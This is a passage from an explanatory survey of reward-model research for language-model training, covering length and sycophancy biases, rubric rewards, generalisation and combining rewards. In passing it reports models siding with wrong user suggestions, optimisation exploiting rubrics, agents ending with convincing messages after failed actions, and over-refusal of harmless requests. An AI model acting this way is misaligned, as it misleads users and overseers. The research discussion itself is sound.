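Removing the direction for length worked fairly well. Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and an expanded correct one of about 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. The older DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was expanded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were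 more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was expanded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced the difference in accuracy between the two lengths in models with either bias. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, it reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07.

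The correction also worked for hedging. Before it, all five models scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge. After it, they scored the direct version higher on questions they had judged correctly and the hedged version higher on questions they had got wrong, which is roughly what one would want. All five models also favoured some positions in a list of options over others, and the correction evened this out in only three.

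Correcting a bias can also remove useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how strongly the reward models' preference for higher confidence correlated with judging the question correctly. For one Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, whose preference for confidence had been partly justified, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged.

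To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with it between 24% and 63% of the time. A Skywork model had the lowest rate and DeBERTa the highest, but the Allen Institute's model, one of the newer ones, reached 58%. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. This is unsurprising, because a direction that represents agreement with the user need not represent whether the user is right.

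The other resistant bias was a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They class this bias as resistant because style is hard to separate from content and probably has several sources. A reward model biased toward the style of the model being trained will give that model's answers higher rewards whatever their quality.

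Average ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed after the length correction, going from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, Fein and colleagues' statistical test only ruled out a loss of five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth reward models on the public leaderboard. Their best-of-64 tests are more relevant to practical use. For AlpacaEval, they re-estimated the length direction from 293 prompts and tested it on 512 others. The average size of the correlation between length and reward within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On the mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are small, and no one trained a policy against the corrected models.

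### Association and cause

All these corrections start from an association between a trait and the reward or the activations, so researchers can't use them to tell whether length improves an answer or merely accompanies something that does. A causal method would estimate how an answer's quality changes when only its length changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that researchers generally can't estimate this from preference data alone. They need either interventions, such as the rewritten answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, or strong assumptions about what causes what.

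Tianqi Liu and colleagues try to remove bias by adding training pairs that include answers written for other prompts, labeled by the rule that an answer to the wrong prompt loses. A long, tidy answer about tax law then loses on a question about knitting, so length and tidiness become poorer predictors of the winner. The method is guaranteed to remove the influence of such features if the assumed causal diagram is correct and the rule always holds. The rule may fail for generic answers, such as a polite refusal, which can suit many prompts. When Singhal and colleagues added similar pairs, answer length grew less on one data set but not on another.

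Removing all of a trait's causal effect can lower quality, however accurate the estimate, because part of that effect may be good, as when length adds information. Quality can also fall when the trait is useless but the developer has subtracted too much. Lamparth and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by applying the correction at several strengths. If quality improves at some weaker strength, the full correction was too large. If it falls at every strength, the correction is probably removing something useful.

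### Rewards with visible weights

Developers could make it possible to see what a reward favours by building it from parts that people can read. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), including Lamparth, tried this in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a long description of how the models should behave, into 329 criteria. Their experiments used the 89 that varied most between answers or that the researchers wanted to adjust. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on those criteria.

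Three open models each graded candidate answers on the criteria and ranked the same answers by how well they followed the constitution. A statistical model that extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings was then used to estimate the criterion weights that best explained each model's rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though its prompt included the full constitution, which discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. No human chose between these answers, so annotators' vanity can't directly explain Gemma's result.

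This preference would not have been visible in an ordinary reward model. But the weight on sycophancy is hard to interpret, because it describes the effect of sycophancy among answers with equal scores on the other 88 criteria, some of which overlap with sycophancy, and because it was fitted to only about 800 rankings. Even with a weight of zero on sycophancy, the reward could still favour sycophantic answers if it also rewarded something that accompanies them, such as warmth.

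Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy. To avoid penalising honest agreement, the grader obtained a new answer to the same prompt without the user's opinion and checked whether the judgement changed. The penalty also covered "performative independence", or moving away from the user's view for its own sake, because this would otherwise have been an obvious way to avoid it. They then used the modified reward to choose the best candidate answer for each prompt and fine-tuned the models to imitate the chosen answers.

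To test the result, they asked each model to rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. As the penalty grew, the gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training prompts had contained only poems and mathematical solutions. With strong penalties, the gap was smaller than in any of the existing models used for comparison. Some of the gap remained, partly because the graders made mistakes that even a large penalty can't correct.

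Another version added sign constraints, so that desirable behaviours could not receive negative weights and undesirable ones could not receive positive weights. The rankings still determined how much each behaviour mattered. The results were similar to those without the constraints. The constraints are useful mainly as a safeguard, because they rule out a direct reward for sycophancy before anyone has noticed it, although a reward for warmth could still encourage sycophancy indirectly.

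In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name, and changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric reward changed little, with or without sign constraints. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender should get which job, so the reward could barely represent the stereotype.

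The comparison was somewhat uneven because the ordinary reward models trained on 400 corrupted pairs, while the rubric reward used 200 of them along with uncorrupted rankings from the other three tasks. The rubric's limited vocabulary keeps out a stereotype, but it would also keep out any legitimate consideration that the rubric omits.

Adjusting one weight left most other measured behaviour unchanged. Shifting the models' political lean had little effect on harmfulness, although a higher reward for helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal. These results are encouraging, but the procedure optimised the reward only weakly, because it chose among a few prepared answers for each prompt, whereas reinforcement learning lets a policy search for new ones. There was also only one training run per setting. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger optimisation might exploit the rubric,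 and that any behaviour missing from it could become the next proxy.

### What a claim of removal must show

To show that a correction has removed a bias, a developer needs evidence from answers chosen or written under the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing best-of-N or a short training run from the same reference policy, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one. The targeted trait should become less common, and true quality should improve. The developer also has to report changes in other unwanted traits, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify the outcome, but this is nearly true by definition because they define success and substitution by the same quantities.

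The developer should test with at least two reference policies from different model families, because the result can depend on the reference policy. The developer should also report the spread of the rewards before and after the attempt to remove the bias, so that readers can tell a changed preference from weaker optimisation.

The hardest requirement is measuring true quality. When no program can check the answers, developers would have to go back to human judges, who may share the bias. For example, annotators who like a confident tone will not notice that a length correction has made the policy overconfident, and may well report that its answers have improved.

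Even if a model passed every check, it could still have replaced the known bias with another that nobody measured. In the training experiment with the length penalty, a developer who tracked only length, sycophancy and MMLU accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

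## Do reward models work on kinds of prompts and answers they were not trained on?

A correction that works on one set of answers can fail on another, and so can the reward model as a whole. Developers fit it to a limited collection of comparisons and then use it to score answers to whatever people ask. The prompts can be new, as in the example of the tenancy agreement. The answers can be in a new style, for example in French, or far longer than any the annotators read. The standard of judgement can also be new, because the annotators had instructions to reward detail and the new users want brevity. (Training adds unfamiliar answers of its own, as the policy moves towards whatever scores highest.)

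When only the prompts or the style of the answers change, there is still a right ranking, and a reward model that misses it has made an error. But if the standard changes, so that new users no longer prefer the detailed answers favored in the training data, a reward model that still ranks the detailed answer first has learned its training data correctly. Nothing in the two answers shows that the new users want something else. In most experiments the prompts, the answer style and the standard all change together, so the results are harder to interpret than they look.

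### From one data set to another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one public collection of preferences and tested them on others meant to capture the same thing. Three of the collections concern helpfulness and three harmlessness. The paper is mainly about training a large model on labels from a smaller one, but Le and colleagues also trained the large models on the true labels, which gives the cleanest measure of transfer. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the true labels, picked the right answer from a pair.

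| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 77.3% | 64.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 71.5% | 72.6% |

The fall from 79.3% to 61.0% in the first row overstates how badly the model transfers, because Anthropic's comparisons are harder to predict even for a model trained on them. It is fairer to compare models within a column, where the test pairs are the same. On Anthropic's pairs, the model trained on HelpSteer3 did 11.7 points worse than the one trained on Anthropic's own data.

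Across all the collections and two families of models, the average loss in accuracy was 5.2 points. The twelve transfers between helpfulness collections lost 8.4 points on average, which implies an average loss of about 2 points for the twelve between harmlessness collections. Bigger models did not reliably transfer better. Among models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 61.0%, compared with 53.0% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 58.4%, slightly below the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3's 59.4%.

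The datasets differ in many ways. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred answers average 389 and 56 tokens respectively. Anthropic's annotators only picked the better answer, while in HelpSteer3 several annotators graded how strong each preference was. UltraFeedback's judgements came from GPT-4, which scored answers on several dimensions. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the loss to any one of these differences.

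Even for a feature as simple as answer length, the relation to human preference can reverse between collections. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs, but in only 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs. Ignoring ties, always picking the longer answer would be right on 59% of the pairs in Anthropic Helpful and 34% of those in RAIL, a harmlessness collection. In the covariance identity, a reward for length would covary positively with labelled quality in the helpfulness collections and negatively in the harmlessness collections. The same reward could then improve a policy's answers to ordinary questions and worsen its answers to dangerous ones.

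Differences between the annotators' standards could explain a good part of the loss without any error by the reward model. Suppose that the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 were still 79.3% accurate on Anthropic's pairs when judged by HelpSteer3's standards, and that its errors were unrelated to disagreements between the two groups of annotators. It would then score 61.0% by Anthropic's labels if the two groups agreed on 69% of the pairs. That agreement rate is within the range that Casper and colleagues cite even for people on the same project. This calculation shows only that different standards could explain the loss, not that they do. To separate this explanation from reward model error, HelpSteer3's annotators would need to judge Anthropic's pairs.

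### What the training comparisons leave undetermined

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains when comparisons on some answers are informative about other answers. The theory is based on margin and connectivity.

The margin of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two answers. A reward model ranks the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. An error of 0.3 can reverse the ranking when the margin is 0.2, but not when it is 2.

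Connectivity measures how well the training pairs can tell possible reward functions apart, relative to how much those functions differ on the answers that matter later. For two candidate reward functions f and g, it uses the ratio

E_train[(gap_f − gap_g)²] / Var_test(f − g),

where gap_f is the difference in reward that f gives to the two answers in a training pair, and the variance is taken among test answers to the same prompt. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all the candidates.

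Suppose two reward functions differ only in that one adds a point for legal correctness. If only 1% of the training pairs contain one legally correct answer and one incorrect answer, the numerator of the ratio is 0.01. If half of the test answers to questions about tenancy are correct, the denominator is 0.25, and the ratio is 0.04. If politeness differs in half of the training pairs and half of the test answers are polite, the ratio for politeness is 2. Connectivity can't exceed the lowest ratio, so plentiful evidence about politeness does not make up for scarce evidence about legal correctness.

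Pukdee and colleagues prove that the limit on the average squared error grows in inverse proportion to connectivity. They combine this with the margins to get a guarantee, which amounts to

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (average squared error)/k²,

for whichever k gives the best result. Suppose that 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1 and that the average squared error is 0.1. The guaranteed accuracy is 80%. If connectivity halves and the error doubles as a result, the guarantee falls to 70%. If the error stays at 0.1 but all the margins halve, the same calculation with k = 0.5 guarantees only 50%, which is no better than guessing.

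The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the true reward. When choices don't follow that model, the fitted reward depends on which answers people compared as well as on what they prefer. In the earlier example, people choose a over b 75% of the time and b over c 75% of the time. A reward model trained only on those comparisons predicts that people will choose a over c 90% of the time. If people are in fact evenly split between a and c, adding comparisons of a with c would lower that prediction, even though people's preferences hadn't changed.

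In simulations with a known reward, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was poor when connectivity was low and could still be poor when it was high. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

They also tested the theory on real preferences. They kept the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and, for each of four collections, fitted a separate weighted sum of those features to 10,000 preference pairs. They then tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback answers.

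| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two collections whose connectivity was much lower. UltraFeedback did best, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. These results fit the theory, though two factors can fit four results fairly easily, and one would expect UltraFeedback to do well on its own kind of data anyway. PKU-SafeRLHF fits less neatly, because it was no less accurate than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity and a slightly smaller margin.

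Another reward model, from Skywork, labelled the test answers. This gave all four models the same target, but their accuracies measure agreement with Skywork's model rather than with people. The margins come from the learned rewards because nobody can observe the true rewards. To calculate connectivity, a developer also needs a sample of the answers that the reward model will later score, which is feasible to get for a planned legal assistant but much harder for a general chatbot.

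### When only the wording changes

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used paraphrases to compare two kinds of reward model. A paraphrase changes an answer's style but not its meaning, so its rank should stay the same. The usual kind of reward model has a separate layer that produces the score, while DPO's implicit reward depends on the probability the language model assigns to the answer. The implicit kind tends to generalise worse, even though both can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss.

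To see why, consider one small training step on a single pair. If the internal representations stay fixed, the explicit reward of some other answer changes in proportion to

h_other · (h_chosen − h_rejected),

where each h is the representation of a prompt and answer. These representations capture much of the meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually has a similar h and also gains reward.

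The implicit reward depends on an answer's exact wording. Raising the probability that an answer begins with "Certainly" takes probability away from other openings, including "Of course". Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model does no better than chance on answers whose tokens were absent from training, however long it trains.

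They checked this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected answers were four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models had learned to prefer the disagreement and were right only about 2% of the time.

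This test is an extreme case because a model can easily memorise the wording of eight fixed answers. Razin and colleagues also ran more realistic tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training them on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
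| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another set of mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on new wording, as the theory predicts. But when reward models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones scored ten points higher. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work, so their explanation covers changes of wording but not transfer in general.

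An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which rules out one popular explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not write a single valid route.

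### Other languages and specialist fields

In that experiment, explicit reward models lost 8.7 points on average when the answers were paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, but the average does not separate the two changes. GPT-4.1 rewrote every answer and may have reduced some of the differences behind the original judgements, in which case part of the loss would not be due to the reward models. Only the answers were translated, so the test also reveals little about users who write their questions in French or Spanish.

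A reward model that was 97% accurate on mathematics did no better than chance on chat and code. That model was too narrow to use as a general judge, but widely used reward models also have weak fields. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on RM-Bench, a test in which a wrong answer may be longer or better formatted than the right one. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 96.0% on safety, 62.1% on mathematics and 53.4% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Nemotron's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 59.8% on mathematics and 59.4% on code. Some of these errors reflect the familiar bias towards length and formatting, which RM-Bench deliberately tests, rather than an inability to judge mathematics or code.

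Agents are probably even harder for reward models to judge. Their output is a series of actions, such as searches and changes to files, and an agent can end with a convincing message even when its actions achieved nothing. Le and colleagues tested transfer between data sets, and Razin and colleagues tested rewording, but neither included agent tasks, so their figures do not measure how well reward models judge agents.

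### When the prompt states the standard

A reward model should be able to apply a preference stated in the prompt, even though it can't infer an unstated one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a separate prompt to suit each one. For a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model is given one of the prompts and must score the matching answer highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

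Each prompt states the preference explicitly, so a wrong choice is an error, which it would not be if tastes had changed without the prompt saying so. The styles also differ clearly. Zhou and Li rated each style on five scales of five levels and kept the four styles at least 8 steps apart, out of a possible 20.

The best of 24 reward model configurations picked the right answer 49.27% of the time. It was a general language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four answers together. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters did almost as well, at 49.16%. The Skywork model got 70% of individual pairs right, but picking the best of four answers requires three correct comparisons at once.

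Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for. The Skywork model put the four answers in the same order for all three versions 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the much larger model. The larger model was therefore far more sensitive to phrasing, even where the two were equally accurate. The results also fit those of Razin and colleagues. Of two Tülu 3 models with the same underlying language model, the one with a separate reward layer chose correctly 39% of the time, and the one that used its DPO reward did so 31% of the time.

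Language models wrote all of the prompts and answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks. An answer counts as right because a model wrote the prompt to fit it, and actual users might sometimes prefer one of the others. The score of 49% is therefore good evidence that reward models respond too weakly to instructions about style, but not an estimate of how often their choices would disappoint users.

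### Does a better benchmark score mean a better policy?

Accuracy on pairs doesn't show where in the ranking the errors fall. For example, ten answers to one prompt form 45 pairs. One reward model might swap the best answer with the second-best, the third with the fourth, and so on. Another might rank everything correctly except for moving the sixth-best answer to the top. Each gets 5 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 89%. But the first model gives its highest score to the second-best answer, while the second model gives it to the sixth-best.

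Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 (2025) to be closer to actual use. In most of it, reward models must pick the best of four answers to new prompts written by people, and they score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. These scores predicted results well in best-of-N sampling but less reliably in PPO training, where a high-scoring reward model could still produce a weak policy if the two came from different base models. This is expected from the covariance identity, which depends on the reference policy's answers.

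Later results are similar. Le and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of four UltraFeedback answers, and the models with better pairwise accuracy also chose better. However, choosing among answers is close to the benchmark task, and they did not train policies. Yu and colleagues did, and the reward model with the lower benchmark score produced the better policy. They trained the same language model once against a Skywork reward model, which they chose for its 96.0% on the safety part of RM-Bench, and once against their own, which scored 90.2%. The policy trained with their own reward model refused harmless requests slightly less often, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers to general questions to be better. The comparison is not quite fair to Skywork, because only Yu and colleagues' model could read a description of the desired behaviour.

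A benchmark is still useful for rejecting reward models. A reward model that scores near chance on code will not improve the code a policy writes, except by luck. For choosing among the models that pass, a short best-of-N test on the intended policy, like the one recommended for corrections, is probably more informative than a few extra points of benchmark accuracy.

### Broader data and anchored features

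The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons from more kinds of prompts, and results from Le and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 54,000 training pairs, did better on HelpSteer3 than those trained on Anthropic Helpful, which has about 115,000. The difference was 3.5 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. The theory of connectivity offers an explanation, which is that another thousand pairs that differ only in politeness do not help the model score legal answers, while a few hundred pairs that differ in legal correctness could help a lot.

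Broader data can't resolve a conflict between annotators' standards. If half of the annotators were told to prefer detail and the other half brevity, and the prompts don't indicate which instruction applied, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the two styles equal rewards, which suits neither group. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

Le and colleagues propose a way to lose less in the first place. Their idea is that a pretrained language model already has features that are useful for judging many kinds of answers, and that training on one collection can distort them. Their method, anchoring, adds a penalty to the training loss:

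loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared change in the internal features).

Le and colleagues tested anchoring on large models that learned from a smaller model's labels. Without anchoring, these models scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on true labels from the target collection. With anchoring, the gap was 5.5 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing the extra loss caused by the weaker labels, which fell from 1.15 points to 0.23. The remaining 5.2 points were a loss that also occurred in models trained on true labels from outside the target collection. Le and colleagues did not use anchoring on those models, so it is unclear whether it would reduce this larger loss.

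Anchoring failed in one case. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's pairs, below the 59.4% of the smaller model that had supplied its labels, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to did not fix this. Preserving the old features can't help much if the preferences in the two datasets differ.

Another method in the same comparison, SEAM, had the large model write reasons based on general principles before the smaller model chose a label. After training on HelpSteer3 this way, Qwen scored 67.6% on Anthropic's pairs, compared with 58.4% after training on the true labels. On HelpSteer3 itself, it scored 64.2% with SEAM and 79.2% with the true labels. Fitting one group's choices closely can evidently weaken judgement that would have carried over to other data, though SEAM did not transfer better in every case.

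### Reward models that read a principle

If the standard for judging answers varies, a developer can give it to the reward model in words. RewardAnything is an 8-billion-parameter model that takes a written principle, a prompt and a list of answers. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles, such as favouring concise language without jargon, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding rankings that agreed with the consensus of four leading language models.

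The first test of RewardAnything was the hard part of RM-Bench, where a plain correct answer competes with a detailed, well-formatted wrong one. Given a principle that put accuracy above presentation, RewardAnything scored 84.4%, compared with 52.6% for the Skywork model. Qwen3-8B, the ordinary language model from which RewardAnything was trained, already scored 74.4%, so most of the gain did not come from the special training. A general model that can read instructions was thus much less prone to the bias toward detailed, well-formatted answers than a reward model trained on comparisons.

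On the 50 unseen principles, RewardAnything agreed with the reference ranking on 81.9% of pairs, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. When Yu and colleagues left the principles out of training and testing, the score fell to 67.4%. When they trained the model to imitate the reference judgements instead of using reinforcement learning, it fell to 62.3%, well below Qwen3-8B's score. Without written reasoning it was 73.9%, so the full benefit requires generating extra text for every judgement.

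These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The same four language models supplied the training and test labels, and one of them, GPT-4.1, later judged the trained policy's answers. If all four favor certain phrasing, RewardAnything could have learned to favor it too and scored higher for it in every test. Yu and colleagues kept only the test rankings that two human annotators accepted, but accepting a ranking is easier than producing one, and people who do so may miss a bias the models share.

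The principle can also be at fault. Yu and colleagues found that principles worked better when they had clear priorities and structured rules. If a principle omits something, the model relies on its existing preferences, and one that asks for detailed answers makes it reward length again. Strong optimisation against written criteria can also raise the score while lowering quality, as the medical experiments with rubrics showed. Yu and colleagues trained a policy on 2,000 safety prompts, which is a modest test of whether a principle would hold up better under such optimisation.

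### Specialists combined into one judge

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each field. This could recover the loss that Le and colleagues measured, 5.2 points on average and 11.7 in the worst case for Llama. To avoid running many models at once, developers can then distil these specialists by training a single model to reproduce their scores.

This method works only for fields that have a specialist, and each specialist needs its own sound comparisons. The combined judge can copy the specialists' errors along with their knowledge. In a field that none of them covered, it is as untested as any other reward model. Some prompts also belong to two fields. If a tenant asks whether a landlord may refuse to install medical equipment, the legal specialist might give an answer a score of 2.1 and the medical specialist a score of 0.4. These scores can't be compared directly because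 the two specialists may use different scales.

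## Why can two learned rewards not simply be added?

A developer with separate reward scores for law and medicine, or for helpfulness and safety, can add them, usually with weights. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this weighted sum as the way multi-objective RLHF merges its reward models, and calls conflicts between the rewards an ongoing challenge. The problem with adding the scores is what they mean, not the math.

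### What addition gets right

Suppose a developer trains one policy, π₁, on the reward r₁ and another, π₂, on r₂, with the same reference policy and the same β. Each optimal policy is the reference policy times exp(r/β), apart from normalisation. Multiplying the two counts the reference policy twice, so the developer divides by it once:

π₁ · π₂ / π_ref ∝ π_ref · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β),

where ∝ means "equal up to normalisation". The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the sum of the rewards, so in principle the developer can combine the two policies without training a third.

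When a parent asks how much painkiller to give a feverish child, a model can state the dose, state it and suggest checking with a pharmacist, or only refer the parent to the pharmacist. Suppose the reference policy gives these three answers equal probability, a policy trained for helpfulness gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and one trained for caution gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The combined policy gives them 26%, 52% and 22%, so the second answer becomes the most likely, though it was not the most likely under either trained policy.

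If the rewards have weights w₁ and w₂, each policy in the product is raised to the power of its weight. When the weights add up to one, the reference policy no longer appears in the product. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same exponential formula to weighted sums of rewards in image generators.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the formula into multi-objective decoding, a method for generating an answer from several policies at once. Nobody can compute the product for every possible answer, so the method works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it raises each policy's probability to the power of that policy's weight and multiplies the results across policies. It then picks the token with the highest product. Users can change the weights without retraining anything.

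Combining two policies token by token is an approximation, because they can match on the next token and differ on everything after it. Suppose both policies start with token a 60% of the time and with b 40% of the time. After b they produce the same ending, but after a each gives 99% probability to an ending that the other gives 1%. At equal weights, the correct combination of whole answers starts with b 77% of the time, but token-by-token decoding picks a.

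The method still works fairly well. Shi and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, then combined them with equal weights during decoding. This earned 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the policies' parameters. A policy retrained on the weighted sum balanced harmlessness and humour better, but retraining took more computation. All these scores came from reward models, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone don't justify a method.

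Another experiment combined a model tuned for code with two chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the code model, the combination had a toxicity score of 0.6, down from 5 for the code model alone, and its score on a coding test rose from 41.7 to 45.1. With roughly equal weights, the coding score fell to 22.0, so the combination's usefulness for programming depended on the weights.

The weights for combining two policies are hard to choose, even for someone who never sees a reward. A policy trained with half the KL penalty β moves twice as far from its reference policy in log-probability for the same reward, so it counts double at the same weight. Equal weights also give the two rewards equal influence only if the rewards had comparable units to begin with.

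### Averaging parameters instead of probabilities

Running several policies for every token takes a lot of computation. *MAVIS* (2025) describes an alternative that needs less, Rewarded Soups, in which developers train one model per objective and then average the models' parameters according to the weight the user gives each objective. The user then runs a single model.

A network's behaviour is not linear in its parameters, so averaging two models' parameters need not give a policy similar to the product of their policies. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, there are cases where no parameter average produces the optimal policy for a weighted sum of rewards. Even when some average does, its weights may differ from those the user wants to put on the rewards.

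Averaging weights is safest when the models differ little. If only their final linear layers differ, it gives the same result as multi-objective decoding. But flipping the signs of two matrices in an attention layer can ruin a model's average with another model, even though it leaves the first model's behaviour unchanged. The theorem shows only that averaging can fail, and Shi and colleagues note that it performed competitively in earlier work.

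### The unit is how consistently annotators chose

Suppose 60% of annotators find answer A more helpful than answer B, and 95% find B safer. A's learned reward is then 0.41 higher for helpfulness, and B's is 2.94 higher for safety. If the two rewards are added with equal weights, safety counts about seven times as much, and at β = 1 the optimal policy favours B by almost 13 to 1.

That could be right for a dangerous question, but the gap measures how consistently annotators chose, not how much the difference matters. If 95% of them notice that a medical answer lacks the standard disclaimer, but only 60% notice that it gives the wrong dose, the missing disclaimer counts seven times as much as the wrong dose.

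The relative weight of the two rewards also changes when annotators become more consistent. If clearer instructions raise agreement on helpfulness from 60% to 80%, the gap in helpfulness reward between two responses rises from 0.41 to 1.39. Helpfulness then counts more than three times as much in the sum, even though nobody chose to change its weight.

Rewards of different kinds can have very different scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a language model on two rewards, one between 0 and 1 and the other on a scale that depended on the size of the vocabulary. The second reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, purely because of its scale. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar problem in image generation, where a Bradley–Terry preference score and a checklist of zeros and ones behaved so differently that it was extremely hard to find a good weight for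 combining them.

Both papers rescale each reward before adding them, a method from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). GDPO modifies GRPO, a popular training algorithm that draws a group of answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. Developers usually add the rewards first and then rescale the total, which loses information. Suppose a group contains two answers, each graded on two pass/fail tests. If one answer fails both tests, the other gets the same training signal whether it passes one or both. When each reward is rescaled separately, passing both gives twice the signal of passing one.

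When models were trained on mathematics with a length limit, GDPO reached up to 6.3% higher accuracy than GRPO on the AIME competition. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, the rescaled combination improved the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%, while training on either reward alone lowered the other.

Rescaling arbitrarily makes one standard deviation of safety count as much as one standard deviation of helpfulness, both measured across the answers the policy happened to write. If eight answers to a question about knitting are all safe, and their safety scores differ by a few hundredths, rescaling stretches those differences until they count as much as the gap between a safe and a dangerous answer to another question. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) measures the spread over a whole batch, which should lessen this problem.

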